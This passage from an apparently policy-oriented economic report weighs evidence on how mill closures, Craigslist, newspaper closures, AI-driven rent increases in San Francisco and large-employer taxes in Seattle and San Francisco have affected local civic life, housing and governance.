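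Some of the Pennsylvania evidence supports Putnam. Most older kinds of association in the region shrank along with the union locals, and the remaining union members also socialize less with one another. Newman met both men and women who had to hurry home from their shifts to pick up children from daycare or school, pressures that have little to do with minimills.

Other parts of the evidence fit Putnam less well. If people had simply come to prefer television, they would not have filled gun clubs and megachurches, often after a long drive. Some of the causes Putnam names were also partly results of the closures. When a nearby mill shuts, workers who find a job at a distant one have a longer commute. Newman saw license plates from Ohio and West Virginia in the Pennsylvania parking lots.

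Mill closures are the likelier reason that most halls disappeared. A local whose plant has closed soon has no dues to pay for heating a hall, and the unions cut social spending early, when plants began to close in the 1970s and 1980s. Putnam's causes probably better explain why the surviving locals, which still have members, have much less of a social life. A firmer answer would require measuring how much faster civic groups declined in steel towns than in similar towns that never had a steel mill.

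### Craigslist and the politics desk

Newspapers offer better causal evidence, because the technology that hurt them arrived in different places at different times. In 2000, US newspapers earned $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from circulation. Classified ads for jobs, apartments and used cars brought in 40% of the advertising revenue, or about a third of the total, and helped pay for reporting that might not have covered its own costs.

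Craigslist, a website founded in San Francisco in 1995, let people post classified ads themselves, mostly for free. This was a large productivity gain in matching buyers with sellers. Seamans reports in *New Research Looks at Craigslist’s Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers* that the site saved buyers of classified ads an estimated $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. Much of that saving was lost newspaper revenue.

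Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, used Craigslist's gradual expansion to measure its effects. The site served only the San Francisco area until 2000, then reached 115 locations by 2005 and 331 by 2008. For each outcome, such as newspaper staff size, they compared the change after Craigslist arrived in a county with the change over the same years in counties it had not yet reached. Suppose newspapers in newly served counties cut three jobs on average while newspapers elsewhere cut two. They would attribute one of the three lost jobs to Craigslist and the other two to whatever was affecting newspapers everywhere.

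This comparison works only if Craigslist did not choose places where newspapers were about to decline anyway. It opened first in big cities, which also got faster internet sooner. But once Djourelova and colleagues accounted for population and internet quality, when it arrived was unrelated to the characteristics of local newspapers. The company also charged for few of its ads and showed little interest in maximizing profit, so it had less reason than most to target weak competitors.

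Newspapers relied on classified ads to different degrees, which provided a further check on whether Craigslist caused the damage. Papers that employed a manager just for classifieds in 2000 devoted about 35% more pages to them than similar papers without one. Those papers should have suffered most if Craigslist was the cause, but there is less reason to expect that pattern if the cause was something else about the internet, such as free national news.

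Newspapers that relied on classifieds suffered most. In an earlier version of their paper, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021) found that newspapers cut about 1.2 jobs on average after Craigslist arrived, or 6% of their staff, and that those with a classifieds manager cut 14%. Few newspapers closed because of Craigslist, at least in the years they studied. Editors who covered politics lost their jobs disproportionately, while sports and entertainment were largely unaffected.

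*The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Butts, 2025) reports that, in the published study, mentions of candidates in local congressional races fell by an average of 12%. The 2021 version of the study put the drop in coverage of local representatives at around 30%, so it is more certain that coverage fell than by how much. Coverage shrank most before primary elections, when voters cannot rely on party labels to choose between candidates.

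Newspaper circulation fell, mainly among people interested in news, who did not replace their local paper with national papers, television or news websites. Turnout in presidential and House elections did not change significantly, but fewer voters split their ticket between parties, and ideologically extreme candidates for Congress ran more often and did better. This is likely because voters who know little about a candidate rely on their opinion of the national party.

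These estimates are causal and more convincing than any evidence available for the union halls, but they concern elections to Congress, and a city council could be affected differently. Butts reports that coverage of local politicians declined by a similar amount. The loss of coverage might matter more in council elections, because many are officially nonpartisan and voters don't even have a party label to go by. That is an inference, since the study did not measure council votes.

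### How closures raise the cost of borrowing

Cities and counties borrow by selling bonds, and the interest rate they pay depends partly on how much investors trust their management. *Financing dies in darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) found that this rate rises by 5 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) after a local newspaper closes. Small increases add up because governments borrow large sums for many years. A hypothetical county that borrows $65 million at a rate 10 basis points higher pays an extra $65,000 a year, or $650,000 over ten years. The paper's estimate of the average extra cost per bond issue is also $650,000.

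Gao and colleagues argue that borrowing costs rise after a newspaper closes because fewer reporters are monitoring officials. A reporter who reads the budget and attends the finance committee may expose an inflated contract, and an official who expects this has a reason not to sign one. When the paper closes, officials run less risk of exposure, and investors ask for a higher return to cover the risk that money will be wasted. Gao and colleagues found that government wages and deficits were higher after closures. Governments were also more likely to refinance bonds early at high cost and to choose an underwriter privately instead of taking competing bids, decisions that few residents would hear about without a reporter.

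Neighboring areas that kept strong news coverage saw no rise in borrowing costs, according to Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*. A regional slump is therefore unlikely to explain both the newspaper closures and the higher borrowing costs, and Gao and colleagues describe their estimate as causal. The comparison is weaker evidence against trouble confined to one county, such as the closure of its main employer. But Brookings' *How closures of local newspaper increase local government borrowing costs* notes that the effect was stronger in states with low-quality governance. This supports the causal interpretation, since scrutiny by reporters should matter most in those states.

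The evidence that borrowing costs rise after newspapers close is stronger than the evidence on why they rise, though residents pay the higher interest whatever the cause. Higher wages and deficits are associated with closures, but that does not prove that the loss of reporters caused them. Investors might also charge more simply because they have less information, even if officials behave as before.

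Rebuild Local News, which campaigns for local journalism, extends the result to the whole country and estimates $1.1 billion in extra borrowing costs. It applies an average premium of 8.6 basis points to the share of borrowing it assigns to places without adequate local news. This assumes that losing a paper has the same effect as going without one for years, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Their results also don't measure the cost of Craigslist, because they studied newspapers that closed, while Craigslist mainly made newspapers smaller.

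### AI summaries and automated meeting notes

US newspapers had more than 450,000 jobs in 1990, and employment has fallen by 82% since then, according to reportearth's *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*. Most of that decline came before AI search summaries, which answer a question at the top of the results page, often with information from news sites. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it did not. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits.

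Pew's comparison doesn't show that summaries reduce clicks, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question, and people may click less on those questions anyway. The comparison also covered searches of every kind and did not measure local news traffic or newsroom staffing, so it cannot show that summaries have led to job losses among local reporters. It still gives local papers reason to worry. When Craigslist took their advertisers, they kept their readers at least until the coverage got worse, but search summaries can draw readers away directly while still depending on someone to report the story.

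AI could also make local reporting cheaper. Covering a council, a school board and a planning commission can take several evenings a week, and software can now transcribe the recordings and flag the passages that mention a developer or a tax break. Michigan Radio, a public station, worked on such a tool with the Associated Press in 2023. With this kind of software, a newsroom with two reporters could cover boards that no reporter had attended for years.

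The time savings are largest for listening to meetings, but much of what Gao and colleagues mean by monitoring happens outside them. A transcript contains only what officials said in public. If they have signed a secrecy agreement with a data center developer, someone still has to request the documents, call the landowners and find out who the company is.

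## Housing in San Francisco during the technology and AI booms

Unlike the steel towns, San Francisco gained employers, high salaries and newcomers during the technology boom of the 2010s, and again in the mid-2020s as AI companies hired there. Nearly 260,000 of the city's households, more than 60%, rent their homes. Rising property values don't benefit them, so they gain from a boom only if they can stay and their pay rises faster than their rent.

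### Who gained from technology jobs

The best-known estimate of how many other local jobs a high-tech job creates comes from the economist Enrico Moretti. In *The New Geography of Jobs* (2012), he estimated that each new high-tech job in a US city eventually leads to about five others, two for professionals such as lawyers and three for workers such as waiters and carpenters. In *Do Low-Skilled Workers Gain from High-Tech Employment Growth?* (2019), Lee and Clarke found that each new high-tech job in Britain led to only 0.7 others, mostly for low-skilled workers.

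Some of the gap comes from what each estimate covers. Moretti's figure describes American cities over about a decade. Lee and Clarke studied 2009 to 2015, when Britain was recovering from a financial crisis, and counted only jobs in local services. Housing may also matter. Extra cooks and nurses need somewhere to live, so in a city that adds few homes, more of the engineers' spending should go to landlords and less should create jobs. San Francisco is therefore an unlikely place to find a multiplier of five, even though people who quote the number have that kind of city in mind.

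Estimates of the effect on pay also conflict. In *The wider impacts of high-technology employment*, Kemeny and Osman found a small average gain, but research at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) found losses for low-skilled workers. Lee and Clarke's results for Britain are closer to UCLA's. More low-skilled people found work, but their average wage fell, especially once housing costs were included. Part of that fall may have happened because the new jobs paid badly and lowered the average, not because anyone's pay was cut.

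The two American findings can both be right, because Kemeny and Osman averaged over everyone in local services, including well-paid people, and over many cities with cheaper housing than San Francisco's. Suppose a boom raises all local wages by 3% and rents by 8%. A nurse who earns $120,000 and spends a quarter of it on rent earns $3,600 more a year and pays $2,400 more in rent, for a net gain of $1,200. A cleaner who earns $40,000 and spends half of it on rent earns $1,200 more and pays $1,600 more in rent, for a net loss of $400, even though the two workers gain an average of $400.

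Technology companies also affect housing through their shares. Employees often own stock that they cannot easily sell until the company lists on a stock exchange. Hartman-Glaser, Thibodeau and Yoshida, in *Cash to Spend*, found that house prices near a company's headquarters rose by 0.7% to 0.9% around its listing, or roughly $10,500 to $13,500 for a $1.5 million house. The effect of any one listing was modest, but San Francisco had many listings in the 2010s.

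### Rent control and new building

San Francisco has provided some of the best causal evidence on what protects tenants during a boom. In 1994, its voters extended rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980, while newer ones stayed exempt. *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019) compared tenants who were already living in the two kinds of building when the law passed. Tenants had probably not chosen a 1979 building over a 1981 one because they expected the law, so later differences between the groups plausibly came from rent control.

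San Francisco's 1994 expansion of rent control made tenants up to 20% more likely to stay at their address, and more likely to stay in the city. But landlords responded by redeveloping buildings or selling apartments to people who would live in them, which cut the supply of rental housing in the affected buildings by 15%. Diamond and colleagues estimate that this loss raised rents across the city by about 5%. The law therefore protected existing tenants partly at the expense of people who looked for an apartment later.

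In neighborhoods where prices were rising quickly, recent arrivals in rent-controlled apartments were less likely to stay than similar tenants without rent control. Landlords there had the most to gain from getting these tenants out, and some apparently succeeded.

The effects of new housing are harder to study because developers build where they expect rents to rise. *Does Building New Housing Cause Displacement?* (Pennington, 2021) avoids this problem by using serious building fires in San Francisco, which open up sites that developers did not choose. Rents within 100 meters of the resulting new buildings fell by about 2%, and nearby renters' risk of moving to a poorer neighborhood fell by 17%. More affluent people also moved in nearby, so the area became richer even though fewer existing tenants had to leave.

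New construction can also help renters who live far from the new building. In *The Effect of New Market-Rate Housing Construction on the Low-Income Housing Market*, Mast traced where people in new apartments had lived before, who moved into the homes they left, and so on. He estimated that 100 new market-rate homes open up 45 to 70 homes in neighborhoods with below-average incomes, mostly within five years. Rent control works much faster, since it protects sitting tenants from the day it takes effect. New construction and rent control are compatible as long as rent control exempts new buildings, as San Francisco's does.

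### What the rent figures of 2026 measure

During the AI boom, San Francisco's median rent rose 25.6% in a year, and rents there rose faster in 2026 than in any other major US city, according to *Mayor Lurie Unveils Sweeping Package*, a September 2026 statement from the San Francisco Mayor's Office. Only 2.2% of apartments in the city's multifamily buildings were vacant and available in June, compared with 4.5% in Oakland, 4.1% in San Jose and 3.4% in New York.

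Other published figures for the annual increase go as low as about 8%. The Frisc (2026), a local news site, cites a rise of 19% for one-bedroom apartments on two listings services, Zumper and Apartment List. Much of the spread comes from timing. In December 2025, according to Mission Local (2025), rents were still heading back toward pre-pandemic levels, with the average one-bedroom at nearly $3,300. The following July, Song (2026), in *San Francisco rent prices hit new records*, reported a median above $4,000 for the first time. A twelve-month figure that ends in winter therefore misses much of the surge. (Dividing $4,000 by $3,300 would suggest a 21% rise in seven months, but one number is an average and the other a median, so that calculation isn't safe.)

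Measured rents also depend on which apartments are counted. The median on a listings site rises if more expensive apartments come up for rent, even if no landlord raises a price. An index that follows the same apartments over time avoids this problem. Figures for the whole metropolitan area include suburbs where demand may be weaker.

The largest difference is between the rents landlords ask of new tenants and the rents all tenants pay. The San Francisco Rent Board, the city agency that administers rent control, allows an annual increase of 1.6% for most existing tenants under rent control in the year to February 2027. In a hypothetical group of ten apartments, the tenants in nine stay, and their rent rises from $2,000 to $2,032. The tenth is rented to someone new at $4,000, up from $3,200 a year earlier. Asking rents have risen 25%, but the average rent paid has risen about 5%, from $2,120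 to about $2,229.

The 25.6% increase in asking rents describes what people faced if they were arriving in San Francisco, leaving a partner, having a child or losing their apartment. It does not mean that the typical tenant paid a quarter more. Asking rents may understate the increase for people who were looking, since Ludden (2026), in *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'*, reported bidding wars over rentals. For tenants with rent control, the surge mainly raised the rent they would face if they had to move, and it gave their landlords more reason to want them to leave.

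### Eviction notices, lockouts and moves

Landlords have at least been trying to act on that incentive. In the year to February 2026, they filed 1,488 eviction notices with the city, 44% more than the year before, according to the San Francisco Rent Board's *2025-2026 Rent Board Annual Report on Eviction Notices* (2026). That total includes 415 notices for unpaid rent, which landlords do not have to file, so a change in their number could reflect a change in paperwork. Without them, the total still rose 43%, from 749 to 1,073.

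Two kinds of complaint about tenants' behavior account for 297 of the 324 additional notices. Notices alleging a breach of the rental agreement rose from 151 to 331, and those alleging a nuisance rose from 288 to 405. Landlords have a lot of discretion over such complaints. In *San Francisco Supervisors to Vote on Restricting Nuisance Evictions* (Velasquez, 2026), Myrna Melgar, a member of the Board of Supervisors (the city's legislature), said she doubted tenants had become 40% more annoying. By contrast, notices for renovation work, which usually require permits and a construction project, fell by 11%.

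A notice is only the start of an eviction, however. If the tenant does not leave, the landlord has to sue, and if the landlord wins and the tenant still stays, a sheriff's deputy carries out a lockout. The Frisc gathered figures for each stage:

| Stage | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices filed with the Rent Board | 920 | about 1,490 | over 1,000 by early September (Mayor's Office) |
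| Eviction lawsuits | about 3,070 (July 2023 to June 2024) | 3,654 | 1,762 by June 26 |
| Sheriff's lockouts | 819 | 924 | 436 in the first half |

Lawsuits outnumber notices because so many concern unpaid rent. Notices, lawsuits and lockouts all rose in 2025. In the first half of 2026, when rents were rising quickly, lawsuits continued at about the 2025 pace and lockouts ran slightly below it. The city counted more than 1,000 notices and described this as on pace for the most in nearly a decade. But if the count runs to the end of August, it works out to around 1,500 a year, close to the 2025 total. In 2016, near the height of the previous boom, landlords filed 2,173 notices.

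Eviction notices were again a poor guide to lockouts in 2025. Mission Local (2025) reported that notices for unpaid rent rose from 14 a month in 2024 to 49 a month in the first eight months of 2025. Over about the same period, eviction orders reaching the sheriff fell from 88 a month to 84. Court cases take time, so some of the later notices may still have led to lockouts. San Francisco also gives tenants facing eviction a free lawyer, and many cases end in a settlement. One regional estimate put the city's eviction rate at 1.2%, the second lowest in the Bay Area.

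But lockouts are a poor measure of displacement, because most people who have to leave do so well before a lockout. Some accept a buyout, a lump sum from the landlord in exchange for moving out. The city requires landlords to file these agreements, and the San Francisco Rent Board's *Rent Board Annual Report on Buyout Agreements* (2026) lists the apartments involved. Tenants who leave after an informal threat, or because they cannot pay the rent, appear in no record. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF landlord skirts rent control laws* (2026) describes a couple with a small son who were displaced without being evicted. They moved out when a new landlord nearly doubled their rent, which was possible because rent control does not cover most single-family homes and condominiums.

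The notices are therefore good evidence that more landlords want their tenants out, but much weaker evidence of how many tenants have left. Estimating that number properly would require tracking individual households' addresses, as Diamond and colleagues did, and comparing their moves with those in a similar period without a boom.

### What the city's "rent emergency" measures can do

On September 10, 2026, Mayor Daniel Lurie declared a "rent emergency" and proposed six ordinances and more than $30 million in spending. The package consisted of ordinary legislation. State law barred the city from adopting broader rent control, which would have done the most to limit rents. The Costa-Hawkins Act of 1995 prevents cities from applying rent control to newer buildings and most single-family homes, and it lets landlords charge new tenants any rent. In 2024, California voters rejected Proposition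 33, which would have let cities expand rent control. Because of this state preemption, the city can limit what a landlord charges a sitting tenant in an old building but not the $4,000 that the next tenant will pay.

Cities have more control over the reasons a landlord may evict a tenant. In *Birkenfeld v. City of Berkeley* (1976), the California Supreme Court allowed cities to restrict those reasons but not to add steps to the state's eviction procedure. The package's most significant ordinance, by Supervisor Jackie Fielder, restricts evictions for unpaid rent. Previously, a landlord could evict a tenant who owed any amount. Under the new rule, the tenant must owe at least about one month of "fair market rent", a federal estimate of what a typical apartment of that size costs (Mission Local, 2026). For a one-bedroom in San Francisco, that was $2,977 in September.

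The threshold is the same whatever the tenant pays, so it protects long-standing tenants most. Someone with a controlled rent of $1,000 can fall almost three months behind before facing eviction for nonpayment, while someone who pays $4,000 crosses the threshold by missing one payment. Critics consider this unfair to landlords, particularly small ones with a mortgage to pay. But it gives the most protection to the tenants whose departure would earn landlords the most. Tenants still owe the unpaid rent, and they can still be evicted for habitually paying late. An attorney at the Eviction Defense Collaborative, a nonprofit that represents tenants, said that about a quarter of the evictions in a sample of its cases from the previous year were for nonpayment below the threshold, and estimated that the law could prevent hundreds of evictions a year. That estimate is rough, because a legal aid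 group's clients may owe less or more than other tenants.

Another proposed ordinance would limit banked rent increases to 10% a year. A landlord who skips the small annual increase may save it and apply several years' worth at once, so someone who has banked 20% can currently impose all of it in one year. Under the proposal, the landlord would have to spread it over two years. The tenant would end up paying the same rent but would have an extra year to adjust or find another place.

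The city also proposed a 25% increase in the payments landlords owe tenants they evict under the Ellis Act, a state law that lets owners leave the rental business. Cities cannot forbid these evictions. The increase, nearly $3,000 per person, would help with moving costs but is unlikely to deter an owner who expects to sell the emptied building in a rising market.

Most of the new money has little to do with the boom. About $27 million would keep roughly 650 very poor households in their homes after their federal vouchers run out at the end of 2026. The vouchers would have run out whatever AI companies did. Another $3 million would give 400 households a lawyer for their whole eviction case instead of only part of it. The Mayor's Office cites regional research in which tenants with full representation were 39% more likely to keep their homes than those with limited help. If lawyers tend to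 give full representation to tenants with stronger cases, part of that difference would have existed anyway.

Meg Heisler, the Anti-Displacement Coalition's policy director, told Mission Local (2026) that the package was incomplete because many tenants are forced out before a case reaches court and landlords have other ways to raise a long-term tenant's rent. The package included no new charge on the companies whose hiring had raised demand for housing.

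Lurie signed Fielder's ordinance on October 29. The same day, he signed a law outside the September package that requires landlords to show the full monthly price of a home, including fees, in online listings and leases. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the advocacy group GrowSF. *San Francisco Is Bringing in New Tenant Protections*, a guide for renters published by the public broadcaster KQED on November 17, covers only these two laws. In mid-November the supervisors were considering Melgar's bill to make nuisance evictions harder.

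These events show little sign of governance capture. The mayor declined to support expanding rent control when he ran in 2024, but moved toward tenants' position as rents rose. Five supervisors co-sponsored Fielder's bill before anyone knew who would oppose it. Most of the city's residents are tenants, and organized groups represent them, which is not the case in many places that host a new industry.

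### How much of the increase is due to AI

City officials and local reporters mostly blame the AI boom, and the timing fits. But San Francisco was also recovering from the pandemic, when many tenants left and rents fell sharply. Christina Varner, who runs the Rent Board, told The Frisc that the vacancies from those years were starting to fill.

The July 2026 rent of just over $4,000 for a one-bedroom was a record in dollars but still lower than the 2019 peak after inflation, if the two figures are comparable. Zumper put the 2019 peak at about $3,700, which is over $4,400 in 2026 dollars because consumer prices have risen by more than 20% since then. A good part of the increase may therefore have been a return to the rents of the previous technology boom.

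The rebound could itself be an effect of AI, if AI companies' new employees rented the empty apartments. The return to offices may also be partly due to AI. A bank that calls its staff back to the office and an AI company that always required office work both add to demand for homes nearby, but only the AI company's share of that demand is due to AI. If the general return to offices were the main cause, other cities with many office workers should have seen similar rent increases, but San Francisco's rents rose faster than any of theirs. That comparison is not decisive, because San Francisco emptied out unusually far during the pandemic and so had more to recover.

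In 2024, San Francisco authorized fewer new homes than in any year since 2010. Slow construction makes rents more sensitive to demand, but it cannot explain on its own why rents jumped in 2026, since building had been slow for several years without a jump of that size.

Rent control also makes asking rents move more sharply, because most tenants stay put and newcomers compete for the few apartments that become vacant. Suppose 10% of the city's 260,000 rented homes change hands in a year. If an extra 2,600 households arrive, equal to only 1% of all renters, demand for the 26,000 available homes rises by 10%. A fairly small number of well-paid newcomers could therefore have a large effect on asking rents, even while most tenants' rents hardly change.

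AI hiring is probably the main reason San Francisco's housing market was so different in 2026 than in 2025, but a smaller part of why the city is expensive. Testing this would require knowing who signed the new leases and where they worked, or comparing neighborhoods near AI offices with otherwise similar ones.

People who agree that demand caused the surge still disagree about whether more building would have prevented it. Alvarado (2026), in *SF's AI Housing Crisis Is Breaking The Rules of Econ 101*, reports that many blame the rising rents and evictions on a lack of housing, while others think the causes are more complicated. Economists have a similar dispute. Louie and colleagues, for example, found that housing in supposedly constrained cities responded to income growth much as it did elsewhere. San Francisco has been acting on the view that it needs more housing. In December 2025, it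 allowed taller and denser buildings in its western and northern neighborhoods, though groups that campaign for more housing said the change did not go far enough.

In July 2026, the supervisors also voted 9–2 to reduce the share of affordable homes required in new market-rate projects from 15% to 5% (Maxwell, 2026, *SF Supes Reduce Affordable Housing Requirement*). A 100-home building would include five affordable homes instead of fifteen, so developers would have to build three times as many homes to provide the same number of affordable ones. Supporters argued that the old requirement produced few affordable homes because it stopped projects from going ahead, but they acknowledged that construction costs and financing were still holding many projects back. If so, the new rules may do little until rents rise further or costs fall.

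Pennington's and Mast's findings are good evidence that extra homes help existing tenants, but they do not show that San Francisco could have built enough to absorb a surge that arrived within a year. A large apartment building takes several years to plan and finish. Developers would have needed to start more homes around 2022 to help tenants in 2026, but apartments were standing empty then and few investors wanted to pay for more.

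### What Anthropic's stock-market listing may add

Many people in San Francisco expected the next increase to come from share sales. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, went public on November 19, 2026. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), the company offered about $81 billion of shares, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion.

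The 0.7% to 0.9% increase in nearby house prices that Hartman-Glaser and colleagues found can't be reliably scaled up to a company of Anthropic's size. If a typical company in their research was worth $1 billion and raised nearby house prices by 0.8%, then Anthropic, which is worth 1,750 times as much, would raise them by 1,400%. That figure is implausible, and the reasons it is wrong also make any smaller multiple unreliable.

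A company's value matters less to local housing than how much of the company local staff own and when they can sell. Money from newly issued shares goes to the company, and outside investors may live anywhere. Employees usually have to wait months after a listing before selling their shares. Some may have sold shares privately before the listing and bought homes, so part of the effect on housing may already have happened. Home sellers who knew the listing was coming could also have raised their prices in advance. Ludden was already reporting a shortage of mansions in September.

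Spending on homes does not grow in proportion to wealth either. An engineer with $50 million will probably not buy ten times as many houses as one with $5 million, so scaling up earlier estimates in proportion to wealth would greatly exaggerate the effect of a very large listing. Comparing homes near the headquarters with homes farther away could understate the total effect, because if the wealth spreads across the Bay Area, the comparison misses the price increase that both groups share.

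The effect on tenants is harder still to predict, because Hartman-Glaser and colleagues measured house prices, not rents. Someone who loses a bidding war for an expensive house may outbid another buyer for a cheaper one, which would push up prices for cheaper homes too. But many AI employees rent, and each one who buys a home leaves an apartment for somebody else. The most direct danger to tenants may come from sales, because owners have more reason to offer buyouts or use the Ellis Act when buyers will pay more for a home without a tenant. If the listing has that effect, it should appear in Ellis notices before it appears in rents. There were only 50 such notices in the year to February 2026.

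### Shops, charities and congregations

Residents can also lose the places where they meet, though there is much less evidence on this than on the loss of homes. The Rent Board's notices cover only housing. Shops and charities have less protection than residential tenants. California has barred its cities from controlling commercial rents since the 1980s, so a landlord can ask for any rent when a lease ends.

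In a 2016 survey of nearly 500 Bay Area nonprofits during the previous boom, *Status of Bay Area Nonprofit Space and Facilities*, about two-thirds said they would have to decide within five years whether to move, and more than a third had moved in the previous five. Organizations worried about their rent were probably more likely to respond, and an organization that moves to a cheaper building across town can keep operating. In 2015, San Francisco voters created a fund for "legacy businesses", a category that includes nonprofits and generally requires at least thirty years of operation. Because commercial rent control is banned, the fund offers city money to landlords who give these organizations long leases.

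Pennington found that business turnover rose within about 100 meters of new buildings, so tenants whom construction helps to stay may still lose a familiar shop. The AI boom began with far more empty office space than the boom of the 2010s. This should have made it easier for a charity to find a cheap office downtown, at least at first, but empty office towers are little help to a neighborhood clinic or a corner grocery.

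Evidence on congregations is mostly anecdotal. A church that owns its building is protected from rent increases, but it can still gradually lose members who move to cheaper suburbs. Some drive back on Sundays for years, but they can no longer vote in the city's elections and are less likely to attend planning meetings.

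## Taxing large technology employers in Seattle and San Francisco

A city that gains a technology industry can tax it to pay for housing and services that the industry's growth has made scarce. Seattle and San Francisco have both tried this, and companies have opposed the taxes with threats to leave, campaign money and rival ballot measures. A failed tax is evidence of governance capture only if company pressure explains the failure better than the judgment of voters or officials does.

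### Seattle's per-employee tax of 2018

In spring 2018, Seattle's council considered charging businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue about $500 a year for each full-time employee. The money was for homeless services and affordable housing. Amazon, the city's largest private employer, paused construction of an office tower and said it might not move into Rainier Square, another large development. Mayor Jenny Durkan then brokered a compromise of $275 per employee, as GeekWire reported. The council passed it unanimously, and Amazon resumed construction.

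The compromise lasted less than a month. Opponents began collecting signatures to put a repeal on the November ballot, using volunteers and workers paid by businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Seattle repeals per-worker tax in victory for Amazon, employers* (2018). On June 12 the council repealed the tax by 7 votes to 2, giving up almost $50 million a year.

Seattle's tax of $275 per employee would have cost Amazon about $12.5 million in 2019, according to Fortune (2018), which implies about 45,000 employees. Amazon earned $1.6 billion in profit in the first quarter of 2018 alone, so the tax by itself was a weak reason to leave. But a company may reasonably resist a small tax if it expects the rate to rise, and Amazon said it already paid about $250 million in state and local taxes.

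Amazon's exit threat probably explains why the council cut the tax from $500 to $275. It explains the repeal less well, because the council already knew about the threat when it passed the compromise. The main change over the next four weeks was the signature drive. *Seattle City Council repeals 'head tax' weeks after enactment* (Johnson, 2018) reported that the drive was gaining momentum when the council voted for repeal. Council President Bruce Harrell, who introduced the repeal, said he wanted to avoid months of turmoil. Council members may also have expected to lose in November. Business money sped up the drive, but paid workers still had to find thousands of residents willing to sign.

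The evidence therefore falls short of the standard that Carpenter and Moss set for capture, though the process was poor. The council gave only 24 hours' notice of the repeal vote, which surprised both sides, and residents never got to decide the question themselves. The repeal also didn't secure everything Amazon had put in doubt, since the company said in early 2019 that it would sublet its space in Rainier Square instead of moving in.

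### Amazon's candidates and the payroll tax that followed

Seven of the Seattle City Council's nine seats were up for election in November 2019. Amazon gave about $1.5 million to the political committee of the Seattle Metropolitan Chamber of Commerce, including $1 million a few weeks before the vote. This was a very large sum for a city council race, but only two of the seven candidates the committee backed won. Kshama Sawant, a socialist who had championed the 2018 tax, trailed on election night but kept her seat after later ballots came in. Amazon's donation had become a campaign issue before the vote and may have lost the committee's candidates votes.

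In July 2020 the new council passed a larger tax, known as JumpStart, again by 7 votes to 2. The two members who voted against it were the winning candidates the chamber had backed. JumpStart applied to companies with payrolls of at least $7 million and charged them between 0.7% and 2.4% of the pay of employees who earned $150,000 or more. The city expected it to raise about $214 million a year, more than four times what the 2018 tax would have raised. The pandemic had caused a budget shortfall, which made a tax easier to justify than it had been two years earlier.

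JumpStart has raised far more than that, though unevenly. It brought in $360 million in 2024, $46.8 million less than the city had forecast, according to Capitol Hill Seattle's *$42M surplus one year, $47M shortfall the next* (2025). Seattle's Forecast Council (2026) recorded 12.7% growth in 2025, which puts revenue at about $405 million. Seattle's record does not amount to capture, because Amazon's threats and donations in 2018 and 2019 delayed a tax on large employers by two years, and the tax that eventually passed was about eight times as large as the earlier one.

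### Whether employers left Seattle

Some of the predicted departures did happen. Amazon has moved many jobs to Bellevue, a suburb across Lake Washington. It announced its first big move there in 2019, before JumpStart existed, and raised its target for Bellevue to 25,000 jobs in September 2020, two months after the tax passed. A company can more credibly threaten to move to a suburb than to leave the region, because it can avoid Seattle's tax while hiring from the same pool of engineers, and most of its employees don't have to move house.

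The Downtown Seattle Association's *JumpStart Promised Growth. Seattle Got an Economic Slowdown* (2026), a report from a business group, blames the tax for pushing jobs to Bellevue. It calculates that JumpStart costs affected employers between $1,450 and $9,390 per job in 2026, while Bellevue has no comparable tax. Seattle's separate tax on gross receipts (total sales before costs) is two to four times as high as Bellevue's. The lower JumpStart figure is less than 1% of salary for any job the tax covers. That would rarely justify breaking a lease, but it could influence where a company with offices in both cities puts its next thousand employees.

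Mayor Katie Wilson rejected the claim that JumpStart had weakened the economy, pointing out that the tax had raised much more than the city originally projected and had helped it avoid deep budget cuts (KOMO 4, 2026). But high revenue is only weak evidence that employers stayed. Much of a senior engineer's pay comes in shares, so a rising share price can increase the city's revenue even while the number of jobs falls.

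AI is another explanation for Seattle's weak job market. Seattle's Office of Economic and Revenue Forecasts (2026) says demand for technology workers is low partly because companies expect AI to make their staff more productive and are spending on AI infrastructure instead of hiring. This should affect Bellevue too, so it cannot explain why Bellevue's offices have done better than Seattle's. But Amazon's plans from 2019 might explain that difference even if the tax had no effect. A better test of the tax's effect would compare hiring at companies with payrolls just above and just below JumpStart's $7 million threshold.

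### From Twitter's tax break to a tax on executive pay

In 2011, San Francisco gave in to Twitter's threat to leave. The city taxed payroll at 1.5% at the time, and Twitter, which was growing quickly, was considering a move to Brisbane, a small city just to the south. The Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to exempt new jobs in a run-down area around central Market Street from the tax for up to six years. Any company there could claim the exemption, but it was widely understood that the city wanted to keep Twitter.

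Twitter moved into the area in 2012 and other technology companies followed. The exemption saved employers $1,500 a year in tax for each new job that paid $100,000. The city lost that revenue only if the employer would have stayed without the exemption instead of going to Brisbane. Nobody can say with confidence how many companies would have stayed, since technology firms were expanding all over San Francisco in those years. The exemption ended in 2019, and Twitter, by then renamed X, closed its San Francisco headquarters in 2024.

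San Francisco voters later chose to raise taxes on large companies instead. In 2018, about 61% approved a tax on these companies to fund homeless services. Technology executives funded both sides of the campaign, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce, the city's largest private employer, provided much of the money in favor. Voters also approved the "overpaid executive tax", which took effect in 2022. It applies to large businesses whose highest-paid manager earns more than 100 times the pay of their median San Francisco employee, and its rate rises with that ratio.

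Proposition M of 2024 cut the rates of San Francisco's executive tax by 80% and raised the city's general gross receipts tax to make up the lost revenue. In the Controller's Office report *Raising the Overpaid Executive Gross Receipts Tax / Reducing Business Taxes* (2026), the city's chief economist, Ted Egan, explains that San Francisco had depended too heavily on a few large companies, and that remote work had made it easier for them to move jobs elsewhere. Proposition M therefore spread the burden across more businesses and reduced the tax a company could avoid by moving jobs out.

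### What Proposition D would have cost

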